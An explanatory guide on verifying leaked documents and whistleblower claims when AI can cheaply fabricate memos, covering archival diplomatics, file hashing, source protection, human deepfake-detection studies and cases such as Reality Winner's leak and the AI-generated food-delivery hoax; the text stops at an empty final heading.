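# Verifying claims of wrongdoing when supporting documents may be AI-fabricated

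## What has to be verified, and what cheap fabrication changes

Document verification means finding out whether a document is what it appears to be and whether its contents are credible. Courts, archives, newsrooms and regulators all do it. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) dates the first written rules for it to the sixth century. Until then, people in the ancient world had generally accepted a document as authentic because a temple, public office or archive kept it. Forgers therefore began to lodge their work in record offices, and the emperor Justinian responded by including practical tests for recognising forgeries in his civil code.

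Forged documents are an old problem, but generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made them much easier to produce. Someone who wants to accuse a company can fabricate an internal memo in minutes, so someone with a real memo has to convince people who know it could be fake. The journalist, regulator, lawyer, investigator or compliance officer who receives the material must judge whether it is real.

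In an invented case, an anonymous sender gives a recipient a two-page PDF memo and a screenshot of a workplace chat. According to both, an AI company removed a failed safety test from a public report. The recipient faces the same difficulties that real recipients face.

### Four questions

Most people's first question about such a packet is whether it is real. That runs together at least four questions, and the answers can differ:

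1. Is the sender who they say they are?
2. Is the memo authentic, meaning that the person it names wrote it on the date it bears and nobody has altered it since?
3. Is it reliable, meaning that its author was in a position to know the facts and recorded them in a way that deserves trust?
4. Did the company in fact remove a failed test?

A document's authenticity has to be checked separately from its source's identity, because a real employee can pass on someone else's forgery, and an authentic memo can come from a stranger who lies about their job.

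A forged document can also support a true claim. Fires and wars destroyed many deeds in the Middle Ages, and a right without a deed or other proof counted as non-existent. So owners wrote replacements with the same information and counterfeited the signature and seal. Duranti classes these as false in law and in form, since the supposed author never signed them, but as historically authentic, since the information in them was true. Similarly, an employee at the invented company might have seen the failed test, been unable to copy the memo about it safely, and had a chatbot write a replacement. A recipient who exposes that forgery learns something about the sender but does not yet know whether the test failed.

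An accusation can also be wrong when the document behind it is genuine. Suppose the memo is authentic and contains the instruction to take the failed test out of the public report, but an earlier email, which the sender never saw, explains that engineers had run the test on the wrong version of the model, then repeated it and published the second result. In that case, the recipient has misread an ordinary correction as a cover-up.

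### What archivists mean by the words

Archivists distinguish between a record's authenticity, reliability and accuracy. InterPARES 3 Project's *Intellectual Framework* (2008), from an international collaboration on preserving digital records, defines *authenticity* as "the trustworthiness of a record as a record", meaning that it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. *Reliability* is the trustworthiness of a record as a statement of fact. Archivists assess it by how complete the record's form is and how much control the organisation had over the way its staff made it. *Accuracy* is the degree to which the contents are correct, precise and free of error or distortion.

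None of the three guarantees the next. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *reliability* defines a record as reliable if someone with the right authority made it, followed the proper procedure and completed every step, but warns that this does not ensure accurate content. A registrar can follow every rule and still issue a birth certificate with the wrong date. According to an older glossary from the society, only analysis of the content can establish accuracy. Archivists usually infer the accuracy of administrative and legal records from their reliability, and check it directly only when reliability is very low. The recipient of a leak can seldom make that inference, because the procedure behind the document is also in doubt.

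In *Reliability and Authenticity*, Duranti compares two office memos, and the comparison closely fits the invented case. A manager signs one memo and sends it through the records office. The same manager emails the other straight to an employee, with no copy to the records office and no request for acknowledgement. Both are originals. Duranti argues that a reader may safely treat the information in the first memo as fact but should verify the information in the second. Proving that a record is authentic does not make it more reliable than it was on the day it was made, and neither does adding an electronic seal or time stamp later. If the recipient proved beyond doubt that the invented memo came from a manager's account, that would show that the manager wrote it, but not whether the manager knew what had happened to the test.

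This standard suits routine administration better than it suits misconduct. People who are hiding something have good reason to avoid creating official records, and an unguarded chat message may be more candid than a signed memo because its author didn't expect it to be kept as a record. When a document has low reliability in the archivist's sense, it is therefore better to check its contents than to discard it.

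Three professions supply most of the methods. Archivists check whether a document fits the organisation that supposedly made it. They use diplomatics, which judges documents by their form, the procedure that produced them and their links to other records. Forensic examiners test the object or file itself, for example by checking whether the ink is as old as the date on the page, a test given in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary entry *authenticity*. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) investigators, who work from publicly available material, look outside the document for traces that the alleged events would have left.

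### What forgery used to cost

Before generative AI, a document's length, detail and technical fluency were some evidence that it was authentic. A feature of a document is evidence of authenticity only to the extent that it appears more often in genuine documents than in fakes, a comparison statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. Real work produces detail as a by-product. Engineers who run a test, for example, end up with charts, version numbers and jargon whether or not anyone will ever doubt them. A forger had to invent these details, make them consistent with one another, and know the field well enough to avoid obvious mistakes. Few people would take that trouble, so detail was much more common in genuine documents than in forged ones.

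A supposed whistleblower sent the technology journalist Casey Newton an 18-page technical report that AI had generated. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton wrote that for most of his career such a document would have seemed credible "in large part because it would have taken so long to put together." Now, he wrote, a machine can generate the report within minutes and an employee badge to go with it within seconds. The report's charts and formulas fooled Newton at first, but such details hardly help separate a genuine report from a fake now that a forger can produce them with little effort.

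The expense of forgery never fully protected against it. In 2004, the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a segment that relied on forged memos about President George W. Bush's time in the Air National Guard. Newton also recalls that in 2017 Russian military intelligence leaked emails from Emmanuel Macron's presidential campaign, mixing real messages with fake ones to make the fakes more credible. Intelligence services could always afford good forgeries, but now other people can too, and they can use them for much smaller gains. Chaire L.R. Wilson's *Can You Trust What You See?* mentions reports from China of shoppers who allegedly obtained refunds by sending in AI-altered photographs of spoiled or damaged goods. Hardly anyone would have hired a skilled retoucher for that. The same page describes a California court that rejected an AI-generated video showing a real person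 as a supposed witness, and penalized its submission.

Deepfakes are synthetic media that pass for recordings of real people or events. OpenAI and Meta have both warned American courts about them, though known cases in court are still few, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The low count offers little reassurance because it excludes fakes that went undetected.

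Polished writing is not evidence of forgery either, because managers use chatbots to write real memos. If a manager has a chatbot draft a memo, then reads it and sends it, the memo is authentic. The recipient needs to know who issued the document, and the fluency of the prose no longer helps much in determining that.

### What people can tell by looking

American evidence law relies on the assumption that people can tell genuine material from synthetic, or at least notice when they cannot. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges screen disputed exhibits, juries decide whether the admitted ones are genuine, and lawyers probe authenticity in cross-examination. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University call this assumption "the authentication illusion" and tested it in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on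 the Authentication Illusion* (2026).

They asked 1,783 adults, judges, lawyers and law students among them, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall the participants did modestly worse than chance, by a margin too large to put down to luck. Results differed by medium:

| Medium | Accuracy | Direction of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Too ready to accept synthetic items |
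| Audio | At chance | Too ready to accept synthetic items |
| Video | Below chance | Too ready to dismiss genuine items |
| Text | Below chance | Too ready to dismiss genuine items |

Legal training gave no advantage. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, and they were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Doing the task lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well each person had performed.

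Two other studies also found that people are generally poor at detecting fakes, but their results differ by medium. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2025) tested 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, who scored below 50% on images and slightly higher on text and audio. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that people did no better than chance at spotting deepfake faces in still pictures but were right about two-thirds of the time on video, where they seemed to notice slips in movement, expression and timing. That is hard to reconcile with a below-chance score for video, and the most likely explanation is that the studies used different clips. With 28 items in all, a few persuasive fakes or odd-looking genuine recordings can move the average for a whole medium, so a score below chance may reflect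 the selection as much as human perception. The ranking of media is best treated as provisional. The finding that unaided judgement is poor is better supported, at least for still images, where none of the three studies found people doing better than chance.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues also leaves out most of what a recipient does. Participants sorted items with no sender to question, no other records from the same office to compare and no colleague of the supposed author to telephone. The results measure how well people judge by looking and listening, and cannot show how often an investigation reaches the right answer. The two labels, authentic and AI-generated, also fit documents poorly, because a memo that a manager had a chatbot draft is both. It is also unclear how to apply the table to the invented packet. The memo is text, which participants were too quick to dismiss, but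 the chat screenshot is a picture of text, so the results for either text or images might apply. Wang and colleagues want courts to routinely use technical screening, inquiries into provenance (where an item came from and who has held it), chain-of-custody analysis and expert help to decide authenticity, without letting any single tool settle the matter.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

A recipient can accept a fake or dismiss a genuine document, and getting better at avoiding one error does not automatically help with the other. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), the full study behind the Chaire L.R. Wilson page, is an extreme example. Researchers at the Université de Montréal showed four AI models 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, along with 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they caught an average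 of only 5.9% of the fakes made by one advanced image generator. A recipient who relied on them would almost never reject a genuine photograph, but would accept nearly all the fakes from a generator like that one.

A fake that is accepted as real harms the accused first. The post behind the food-delivery hoax named no company, yet a DoorDash executive still had to tell the public that the practices it described were not DoorDash's, as Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026) reported. Accepting a fake also damages the recipient's reputation and may expose them to legal action. It may also harm the next employee with a true story about the same company, because people will be more sceptical of it.

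Dismissing a genuine document helps the accused. It hurts the sender, who took a risk for nothing, and the people harmed by the wrongdoing, who in the invented case use a model without knowing that it failed a safety test. This error already appears to be common. In Kumar and Burtscher's preliminary survey of 400 American voters, respondents frequently mistook authentic political videos for deepfakes. When Donald Trump posted a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in handcuffs, journalists were unsure whether it was real, according to Poynter, and *The New York Times* got little help from detection tools. A researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) worries that jurors will come to give authentic footage little or no weight, which would increase the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty party gains by calling genuine evidence fake.

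Recipients are also far more likely to learn that they believed a forgery than that they rejected an authentic document. A falsely accused company has strong reason to expose the forgery and usually has the records to do so. When a recipient wrongly rejects an authentic memo, no story appears, the sender goes quiet, and the company has no reason to complain. Recipients who learn only from known mistakes will therefore become more inclined to disbelieve what they receive.

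Even a fake that the recipient correctly rejects takes time to review. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that fabricators can now occupy reporters with material credible enough to need review, on a previously impossible scale, and that this leaves less time for real leads. A newsroom or regulator with a fixed number of staff could reject every forgery it receives and still miss an authentic memo because nobody had time to open it.

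## Receiving the material and protecting its source

The recipient should first keep the packet exactly as it arrived, because the later tests depend on it. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a manual from the United Nations human rights office, sets a standard for this. It covers material that investigators collect from the internet, but its rules also suit a leaked file. Adapted to a leak, the first steps are:

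1. Get the native file, in the format in which the sender held it. A screenshot of a PDF keeps the words but loses most of the data stored with them.
2. Before anyone opens the file, compute its hash, a short number that changes if the file changes. Record it with the date, the time and the name of the person who computed it.
3. Lock the original away and run every test on a copy. Information technology experts recommend at least three copies on two kinds of storage, with one copy in a different place.
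4. Start a custody log of everyone who holds the file, when, and for what purpose.
5. Keep the messages that came with the file, because they show when and how it arrived and what the sender said about it.

The safest place to open the working copy is a computer with no internet connection. A document can carry malicious software, or load a remote image that lets someone else detect that the document has been opened.

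According to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*, a court may admit evidence without a perfect chain of custody, but judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one. The recipient's custody log begins only when the file arrives, so the recipient has only the sender's account of anything earlier.

In the invented case, the PDF arrives intact and the recipient logs its hash. The chat comes only as a screenshot. An export from the company's chat system would be better evidence, but making one would probably leave a record under the sender's name. The recipient therefore accepts the screenshot and logs the reason.

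### What a hash proves

A hash function reads every bit of a file and computes a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. There are 2^256 possible results, so finding a second file with the same hash by trial and error is not feasible. Researchers have built pairs of different files that share a hash under some older functions, so OHCHR tells investigators to follow the currently accepted standard.

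If the memo has the same hash in September as it had in March, nobody has changed the file in between. The hash does not show who wrote the memo, when, or what happened to it before March. A forged memo's hash will match just as reliably as a genuine one's. The protocol uses "authenticity" to mean only that an item has not changed since collection, and notes that lawyers use the word differently.

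A changed hash does not prove that someone altered the text. Saving a PDF again, or sending a picture through an app that compresses it, changes the hash but can leave every word intact. The log also has to be trustworthy, since a dishonest recipient could swap the file, hash the replacement and rewrite the entry. Sending the hash to an outside lawyer on the first day guards against an accusation of tampering without revealing the memo. Sending the hash to the company is riskier, because if employees' copies differ slightly, the company could hash each one and find out whose copy leaked.

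### How authentication can expose the source

An author's name, a creation time or a download record could help show that the memo came from inside the company, but the company could use the same details to identify who leaked it. The recipient's own records carry this risk too, because a careful custody log and a full set of messages would help anyone who seized them identify the source. How far the law protects such records depends on the country and on who holds them.

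One precaution is to keep sources' names out of the log. Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, wrote that she kept interview notes on an encrypted drive and never wrote down a source's name. Johnson (2026) cited this in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* when asking a court to let the FBI search Natanson's home and devices. Johnson also reported that Natanson and an alleged source had set their messages to delete after a day, but that agents found recent ones on the alleged source's phone.

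The best-known case of verification going wrong is Reality Winner's. In May 2017 Winner, a contractor at an American intelligence facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret report about Russian hacking of voting infrastructure and mailed it anonymously to the news site The Intercept, which had to find out whether the report was real.

*Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017) gives the FBI's account of what followed. Around 24 May, a reporter sent photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew and mentioned that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia. The contractor said he thought the documents were fake. On 30 May the site contacted the agency that had written the report and gave it a copy. The agency recognised the report as its own and noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand.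 Its records showed that six people had printed the report. Only one of them, Winner, had exchanged emails with the site, and those emails were about podcast transcripts. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Garrick, 2017), she admitted mailing the report when the FBI questioned her on 3 June. The Intercept published its story two days later.

Many people remember the case for the tracking dots, barely visible yellow marks that many colour laser printers add to each page to record the time of printing and the printer's serial number. The Intercept published scans of the pages, and Errata Security (2017) showed how anyone could decode the dots. They gave a time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017, the day the FBI says Winner printed the report. But the published scans cannot have led the FBI to Winner, because agents had questioned her before they were published. The agency might have read the dots on the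 copy it received earlier, although Mic's *The 'Intercept' is investigating its publication of the NSA document* found it unclear whether investigators did so or even could. Garrick's account of how the agency identified her does not mention the dots. They could have added little, since the agency already had a list of the six people who had printed the report, but they would matter much more to an organisation that kept no such list.

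It is harder to say how much The Intercept's handling contributed. In *First Look to Support Defense of Reality Winner in Espionage Act Prosecution* (2017), The Intercept's editor-in-chief conceded that its practices "fell short" of its standards for protecting sources. The Intercept (2020) denied that its errors had led to her arrest, quoting a *Washington Post* judgement that her own mistakes would likely have sealed her fate. The denial has some merit, because the print records and emails existed before the site did anything, and publication would have prompted a search anyway. But the copy pointed the agency towards people who had printed the report, probably a smaller group than everyone who had opened it. Showing the pages to the contractor also gained the site nothing, since he wrongly called a genuine document fake and then told the agency about the conversation. The Intercept now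 assigns sensitive stories to a team that includes a lawyer and a security specialist.

### When the published words are enough

Retyping a document removes dots, creases and metadata, but the choice of passages can still reveal the source. In the Natanson case, Johnson alleged that a government contractor took a screenshot of a classified report and cropped it so that one of four bullet points was illegible. Three days later, the *Post* quoted the other three. Johnson also relied on records of when the contractor had viewed and printed reports. A grand jury indicted the contractor in January 2026 (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter*).

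AI makes this kind of comparison easier. In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was using a special version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gave the system the text of news articles about the company's internal affairs. The system, which could read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, looked for files or channels containing the published information and listed who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI caught anyone this way.

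Retyping the document doesn't protect the source against a search like that, and paraphrasing helps only a little if few people knew the fact. The number of people with access may matter more than the form of the copy. Before quoting the invented memo or approaching the company, the recipient should ask the sender roughly how many people could open the memo. If the answer is four, the recipient may need to find the same facts elsewhere first.

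The recipient can choose among three forms of disclosure:

| Choice | What it preserves | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full file to one trusted examiner | Metadata, layout and the original hash, so every test remains possible | Everything in the file, but to one person |
| Redacted copy for publication | The wording and appearance of the visible parts | Anything the redaction missed, such as dots, creases or hidden text |
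| Retyped text | The wording | The choice of passages, and any wording unique to one employee's copy |

Redaction can fail without anyone noticing. Errata Security points out that a black bar drawn over a PDF may leave the words underneath in the file. It suggests converting scans to black and white to remove tracking dots, but a reader replied that traces may survive in grey areas. Retyping the document avoids both problems, but readers then have to trust that the recipient copied it accurately.

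The full file of the invented memo should go to one examiner who works offline and has no connection to the company. The recipient can then describe the allegation to the company in general terms without sending a copy. The recipient can disclose more later but cannot take back a file once the company has it.

### Online tools are third parties

Uploading the memo to an online detector or pasting its text into a chatbot also discloses it, because the company running the service gets a copy. The memo's recipient may not know how long the company keeps the material, who can read it or when the company would hand it over. OHCHR warns that relying on outside companies can endanger a confidential investigation, that companies may give in to government pressure for private information, and that some free tools make money by selling user data.

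The danger is greater when the accused is an AI company. If the recipient pastes the memo into that company's chatbot, the leaked text goes to its servers. A detector from another firm might also send the text to the company's models. Any software the recipient uses at this stage should run on an offline machine that the recipient controls.

### Questions for an anonymous sender

Anonymity is common in leaks from AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026, more than all the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. A recipient who insists on a name will therefore lose some real sources.

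Asking for a photograph of an identity card is a poor way to verify a source. Natanson asked government employees for one, which used to be a sensible check, but a forger can now generate a badge in seconds. The request also endangers real employees, because sending the photograph leaves proof of their identity on someone else's device.

Questions about the work are safer and often more revealing. In the invented case, where the sender agrees to answer questions but gives no name, the recipient might begin with these:

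- How did you come across the memo, and what form was it in when you first saw it?
- Have you cropped, retyped or changed anything, or used AI to prepare any part of it?
- What do the abbreviations mean, and which team uses them?
- What happened just before the memo, and what did people do after it?
- Which parts did you see yourself, and which did you hear from others?
- What innocent explanation would the company give?
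- What do you want to happen, and who else has the material?

The recipient should tell the sender that general answers are fine where details would make the sender easier to identify. It also helps not to reveal what the recipient already knows, since a forger can repeat it back.

A chatbot can answer all of these questions fluently, so the answers are useful mainly when the recipient can check them. OHCHR notes that precise claims are easier to prove or disprove than vague ones. For example, if the sender says that the failed test appeared in an early draft given to an outside reviewer, the recipient can look for that draft. A sender's not knowing an answer proves little, because an engineer who saw the test fail may not know who edited the public report.

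The recipient should think carefully before asking for more documents. Retrieving them can create new records of the sender's access, and the request may cause legal trouble. Johnson's affidavit quotes a message in which Natanson asked the contractor for more detail on a report, if he could get it safely. It is better to start with what the sender already knows and to consult a lawyer before asking for anything else.

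### Sorting tips that are cheap to send

Few recipients can question every sender at this length, and figures from neighbouring fields suggest that the volume of AI-assisted material is growing. *AI-assisted employee complaints are on the rise* (Colletta, 2026) reports that almost three in four business leaders in Europe say they are seeing more grievances, legal claims and other workplace complaints prepared with AI. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes* summarises a *Guardian* report in which a caseworker for one British member of parliament said AI wrote about half the emails her office received. Local government lawyers in the same report said complaints were often ten times longer than before, with some reaching 200 pages.

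These figures cover complaints and letters, and a document written with AI help is not necessarily fabricated. They do not show how many whistleblower tips AI writes or how many tips are false. Anonymous reports to companies are also increasing for reasons unrelated to forgery. Keating (2026), in *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, points to job insecurity, general instability and fear of retaliation.

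Some British public bodies have responded to AI-written complaints with word limits and fixed templates, according to 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Guardian* report. Limiting the length of the first message is reasonable if the sender can supply more later. Rejecting tips for sounding like a chatbot is unreasonable because frightened employees may use one to organise their thoughts or disguise their writing style.

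A better approach is to rank tips by how much harm is alleged, whether evidence might soon disappear, and how quickly someone can check one specific claim. For the invented memo, the recipient could start by confirming that the public report exists, that its date fits the memo, and that it covers the model the memo names. A forger can get these details right from public sources, so passing this check only justifies examining the tip further.

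Even a rough check can save a lot of work. Suppose a newsroom receives 200 tips in a month, of which 10 are genuine, and spends 15 minutes checking each. If the check passes 90% of the genuine tips and 20% of the false ones, 9 genuine and 38 false tips remain. The check takes 50 hours and raises the share of genuine tips from one in twenty to about one in five. But it also rejects one genuine tip, and nothing in the newsroom's normal routine would reveal the mistake. A second person should therefore reread a random sample of the rejected tips each month, and staff should reopen a tip if a later one independently describes the same events.

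## Reading the document as a record

With the original locked away, the recipient can read the working copy. It helps to ask what kind of document it is and what work produced it before asking whether its story is true. A forger can make every sentence plausible and still produce something that no office would have written. Diplomatics is the oldest method for noticing this. Its name comes from *diploma*, a Greek word for something folded, which later came to mean a formal deed from a sovereign.

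### From royal charters to office memos

The tests in Justinian's code and later papal rulings covered only the outward form of documents that imperial and papal writing offices were then producing. They were no help with charters several centuries old, which rulers and churches often used to support their claims. In the fifteenth century, the Italian humanist Lorenzo Valla proved that one of the most important, the Donation of Constantine, was a forgery. In it, the fourth-century emperor supposedly gave the pope authority over Rome and the western empire. Yet the text treated Constantinople as the seat of a Christian patriarch, although the city did not exist at the document's supposed date. Anachronisms like this are still among the best grounds for rejecting a document.

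Diplomatics became a discipline because a critic was too quick to call genuine documents fake. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published general principles for judging old parchments and applied them to the charters of the Frankish kings. In Duranti's account, he wrongly condemned a charter of King Dagobert I, which discredited all the Merovingian charters, most of them held in the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had come from Saint-Denis, replied in 1681 with *De Re Diplomatica*, a defence of genuine documents that became the founding work of the field. He sorted about two hundred documents into broad groups and compared their material, ink, script, wording, abbreviations, seals and signatures.

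Two nineteenth-century scholars had ideas that still help with reading office memos. Julius Ficker noticed that the date and place of issue on some charters did not agree, and he explained this by distinguishing when a decision was made from when it was written down. Similarly, a memo dated Friday may describe a decision made on Tuesday. Theodor von Sickel compared documents from a single writing office, which let him judge each one against that office's usual practice.

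Beginning in 1989, Duranti applied these methods to modern records in a series of six articles. The first draws a distinction, more important now than it was then, between a document that has every feature an office's rules require and one that the office really issued. Duranti calls only the second kind "genuine", so a forgery that copies the form perfectly is still not genuine.

### What to examine

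Diplomatic analysis starts with a document's appearance and works outwards to the activity behind it. According to Duranti, this is the only possible direction when the context is unknown, as it usually is with an anonymous leak.

*External form* is everything a person can examine without reading for content, including the material, layout, typefaces, style of language, stamps and seals. Duranti also includes software, because it determines the layout and can reveal where a document came from. She considers annotations the most relevant external feature of modern records. These are marks people add while handling a document, such as initials, "Urgent", a note sending it to another office, a filing code or a date of receipt. They show how the document moved through the organisation. A forger who thinks only about the finished document may forget them, but a genuine PDF exported before anyone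 handled the document would lack them too.

*Internal form* is the arrangement of the content, which Duranti divides into three parts. The opening gives the sender, addressee, date and subject. The main text sets out the circumstances and then the decision or request, often with one decisive verb such as "authorize". The closing contains the signature, the signer's title and notes about copies or enclosures. In a memo, the closing is often almost empty because the sender's name at the top, perhaps with initials beside it, serves as the signature, so an unsigned memo is no cause for suspicion.

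Duranti says that every document needs three *persons* (an author, a writer and an addressee), though one individual can fill more than one role. The author has the authority to issue the document, or is the person in whose name someone else issues it. The writer is responsible for the wording. Digital records add an originator, the person whose account produced or sent the file. Suppose a communications director writes a memo for the chief executive and an assistant emails it. The chief executive is the author, the director is the writer and the assistant is the originator. The assistant's name in the file would not contradict the chief executive's name on the page.

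Software is not one of these persons. In 1990 some archivists proposed that the designers of electronic systems share authorship of the records those systems produced. Duranti rejected the idea, remarking that if she wrote a letter in WordPerfect, WordPerfect would not be its author. By the same reasoning, a manager who issues a memo drafted by a chatbot is its author.

The *act* is what the document does, such as ordering, requesting or reporting something, and the *procedure* is the series of steps the act belongs to. One of Duranti's worked examples is a 1980 letter in which the chief of the Piscataway Indian Nation in Maryland asked the state archive in Rome for copies of a catechism, grammar and dictionary that a Jesuit missionary had written in the nation's language. Duranti classifies the letter as a request in the opening phase of a procedure. This helps with verification because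 a request normally produces further records. If the letter reached Rome, someone there probably noted its arrival and wrote an answer.

Archivists call the links between records of the same activity the *archival bond*. *Research Issues in Archival Bond* (Duranti and Guercio, 1997) says this bond turns a document into a record. Identical documents become different records once people file them with different matters. If a company keeps one copy of a memo with its safety report and another with an employee's disciplinary case, the two copies are evidence of different activities. A document's place in a folder shows the bond in a paper office, but according to a passage in the InterPARES Trust terminology database, someone has to record it in a digital system's metadata.

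### Identity and integrity

InterPARES, the research collaboration that Duranti has directed since 1998, had to decide what authenticity means for records that exist only in digital form. Archivists had traditionally accepted a record as authentic if an organisation had used it in its ordinary business and kept it in unbroken custody. As Duranti explained in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?* (2022), they did so even when the document was a forgery by the standards of diplomatics, because the organisation had trusted it and acted on it.

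Digital storage weakened that approach. A computer may store an email's header, message and attachments separately and assemble them each time someone opens it. Knowing who has held the email does not show that its components are unchanged. InterPARES therefore returned to examining the record itself, and divided authenticity into two parts.

InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) defines a record's *identity* as the attributes that distinguish it from every other record. These include the names of the people involved, the dates it was made, sent, received and filed, its subject, its links to other records and any attachments. A record has *integrity* if it is complete and uncorrupted in all essential respects. This is a looser standard than a matching hash. An email can lose its original layout and keep its integrity if the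 text, names and date survive, but a map has to keep its colours. Integrity also covers the time before the leak, while a hash taken on arrival can only show whether the file has changed since then.

A memo leaked as a PDF is difficult to assess for two reasons. Duranti describes a PDF as a copy of only what a person can see, so data about the memo's history may be missing. The memo has also left the system that controlled it. InterPARES warns that such controls work only inside the system and that taking a record out puts them at risk.

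InterPARES separates presuming authenticity from verifying it. An archivist may presume that a record is authentic after confirming that its creator limited who could change records, guarded against loss and set rules for each type of document. Someone who receives a leak usually cannot confirm any of this, so they have to verify the individual record. Methods include comparing it with copies or backups held elsewhere, looking for it in a register of incoming and outgoing mail, analysing the text, studying system logs and asking a trusted third party. A regulator that can demand records can use the company's registers and logs, but a journalist usually has to rely on the text, outside copies and people who know the work.

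### Four questions for a corporate memo

The full diplomatic scheme has dozens of headings, many of which suit medieval charters better than company paperwork. For a corporate memo, a recipient can reduce it to four questions:

1. **What does this kind of document look like here?** The recipient needs genuine memos from the same company, preferably from the same team and year. Court filings and published investigations sometimes contain them. They should not come from the sender, because a forger could supply matching fakes.
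2. **Who could issue it?** The named author must have held the right post on that date and had the authority to do what the memo does. An engineer can recommend dropping a test from a public report but may have no power to order it.
3. **What step of work required it?** Somebody had a reason to write this memo, to these people, on that day. If the only apparent reason is to inform an outsider about wrongdoing, the memo is suspect.
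4. **Which other records must exist if it does?** An order to remove a test implies earlier results, a draft that contained them, an edited version and probably some reply to the order.

The fourth answer should be written down before the search begins. Otherwise it is easy to assume that whatever turns up is what should have existed, and to overlook the records that are missing. The list should also include who would hold each record. A draft in an outside reviewer's inbox is more useful than one on the sender's laptop, because neither the sender nor the company can easily change it.

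### The food-delivery hoax

The convincing fake report that Casey Newton received in January 2026 illustrates how to apply these questions. The episode began with a Reddit post from a new account named Trowaway_whistleblow. The poster claimed to be a software engineer about to leave an unnamed food-delivery company. According to the post, the company slowed ordinary deliveries to make priority orders look faster, and charged a "regulatory response fee" that paid for lobbying against drivers' unions. The poster also claimed that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped showing better-paid orders to those who quickly accepted badly paid ones, because it knew they would work for less.

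The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X drew more than 36 million views. Newton wrote in Platformer that he found the post compelling, partly because delivery companies had a real history of misconduct. He sent the poster his contact details on the messaging app Signal and got a reply nine minutes later. When he asked for proof of identity, the poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name blurred.

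The report, titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling", arrived the next morning. It was dated 14 October 2024, carried the name of Uber's "Marketplace Dynamics Group, Behavioral Economics Division" and was marked "Confidential" on each of its 18 pages. Most of it described the design of an AI system behind the desperation score, but it also supported every other claim in the Reddit post. One part described ways of evading regulators, an apparent reference to Greyball, a tool Uber had really used to hide from them. The last part proposed using Apple Watch data to find drivers in distress, and listening through their phones for crying or arguments so that the company could adjust its offers.

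Newton at first believed the report because it resembled AI papers he had read, he lacked the technical knowledge to recognise it as nonsense, and he wanted the story to be true. The sender's behaviour then made him suspicious. The sender said that other reporters had the document, asked when Newton would publish, and answered "Not really" when he asked for a current or former colleague who could help explain it. The sender's messages also had frequent spelling mistakes, which the original post did not. Newton checked the badge and found a watermark from Google's AI. When he asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the sender said goodbye and later deleted the Signal account.

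Newton also showed the report to a former engineer at a ride-sharing company, who found various mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies run experiments and describe the findings in narrowly focused documents, and that they do not write down sinister plans to exploit people and evade regulators. Uber Eats, like DoorDash, denied the accusations. A denial alone would have been weak evidence, since a guilty company would probably have issued one too.

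Applying the diplomatic elements to the report gives this result:

| Element | What the report contained | What a genuine record would probably contain |
|---|---|---|
| External form | Charts, formulas and a confidentiality mark | Much the same |
| Internal form | System design, regulatory evasion and plans for surveillance in one paper | One experiment or one design problem |
| Persons | A group and a division | A responsible person, and readers who needed the paper |
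| Act | Description, strategy and proposals together | A finding, a request or a decision |
| Procedure | No step of work that needed all these subjects together | An experiment, a design review or a launch decision |
| Archival bond | Support for each allegation in the Reddit post | Links to earlier versions, test results and replies |

The report's external form was what impressed Newton, and it showed almost no signs of fabrication. The worst fault was how closely the report matched the post. Duranti describes records as by-products of work, impartial towards the questions people will later ask about them. An engineer writing in October 2024 could not have known which accusations someone would make on Reddit more than a year later, and had no reason to cover them all in one paper. A reader can notice this without understanding the formulas, and asking what the report was for inside Uber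 would have raised the problem before any technical review.

The engineer's remark about putting misconduct in writing needs more caution. Greyball was real, and a team could hardly have built it without writing something down. People also record misconduct when they consider it normal, or when they need colleagues to carry it out. But they usually have no reason to describe it in a critic's words. A genuine paper might have recommended different offers for drivers with high acceptance rates without saying what that meant for people who badly needed money.

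### What a forger can copy

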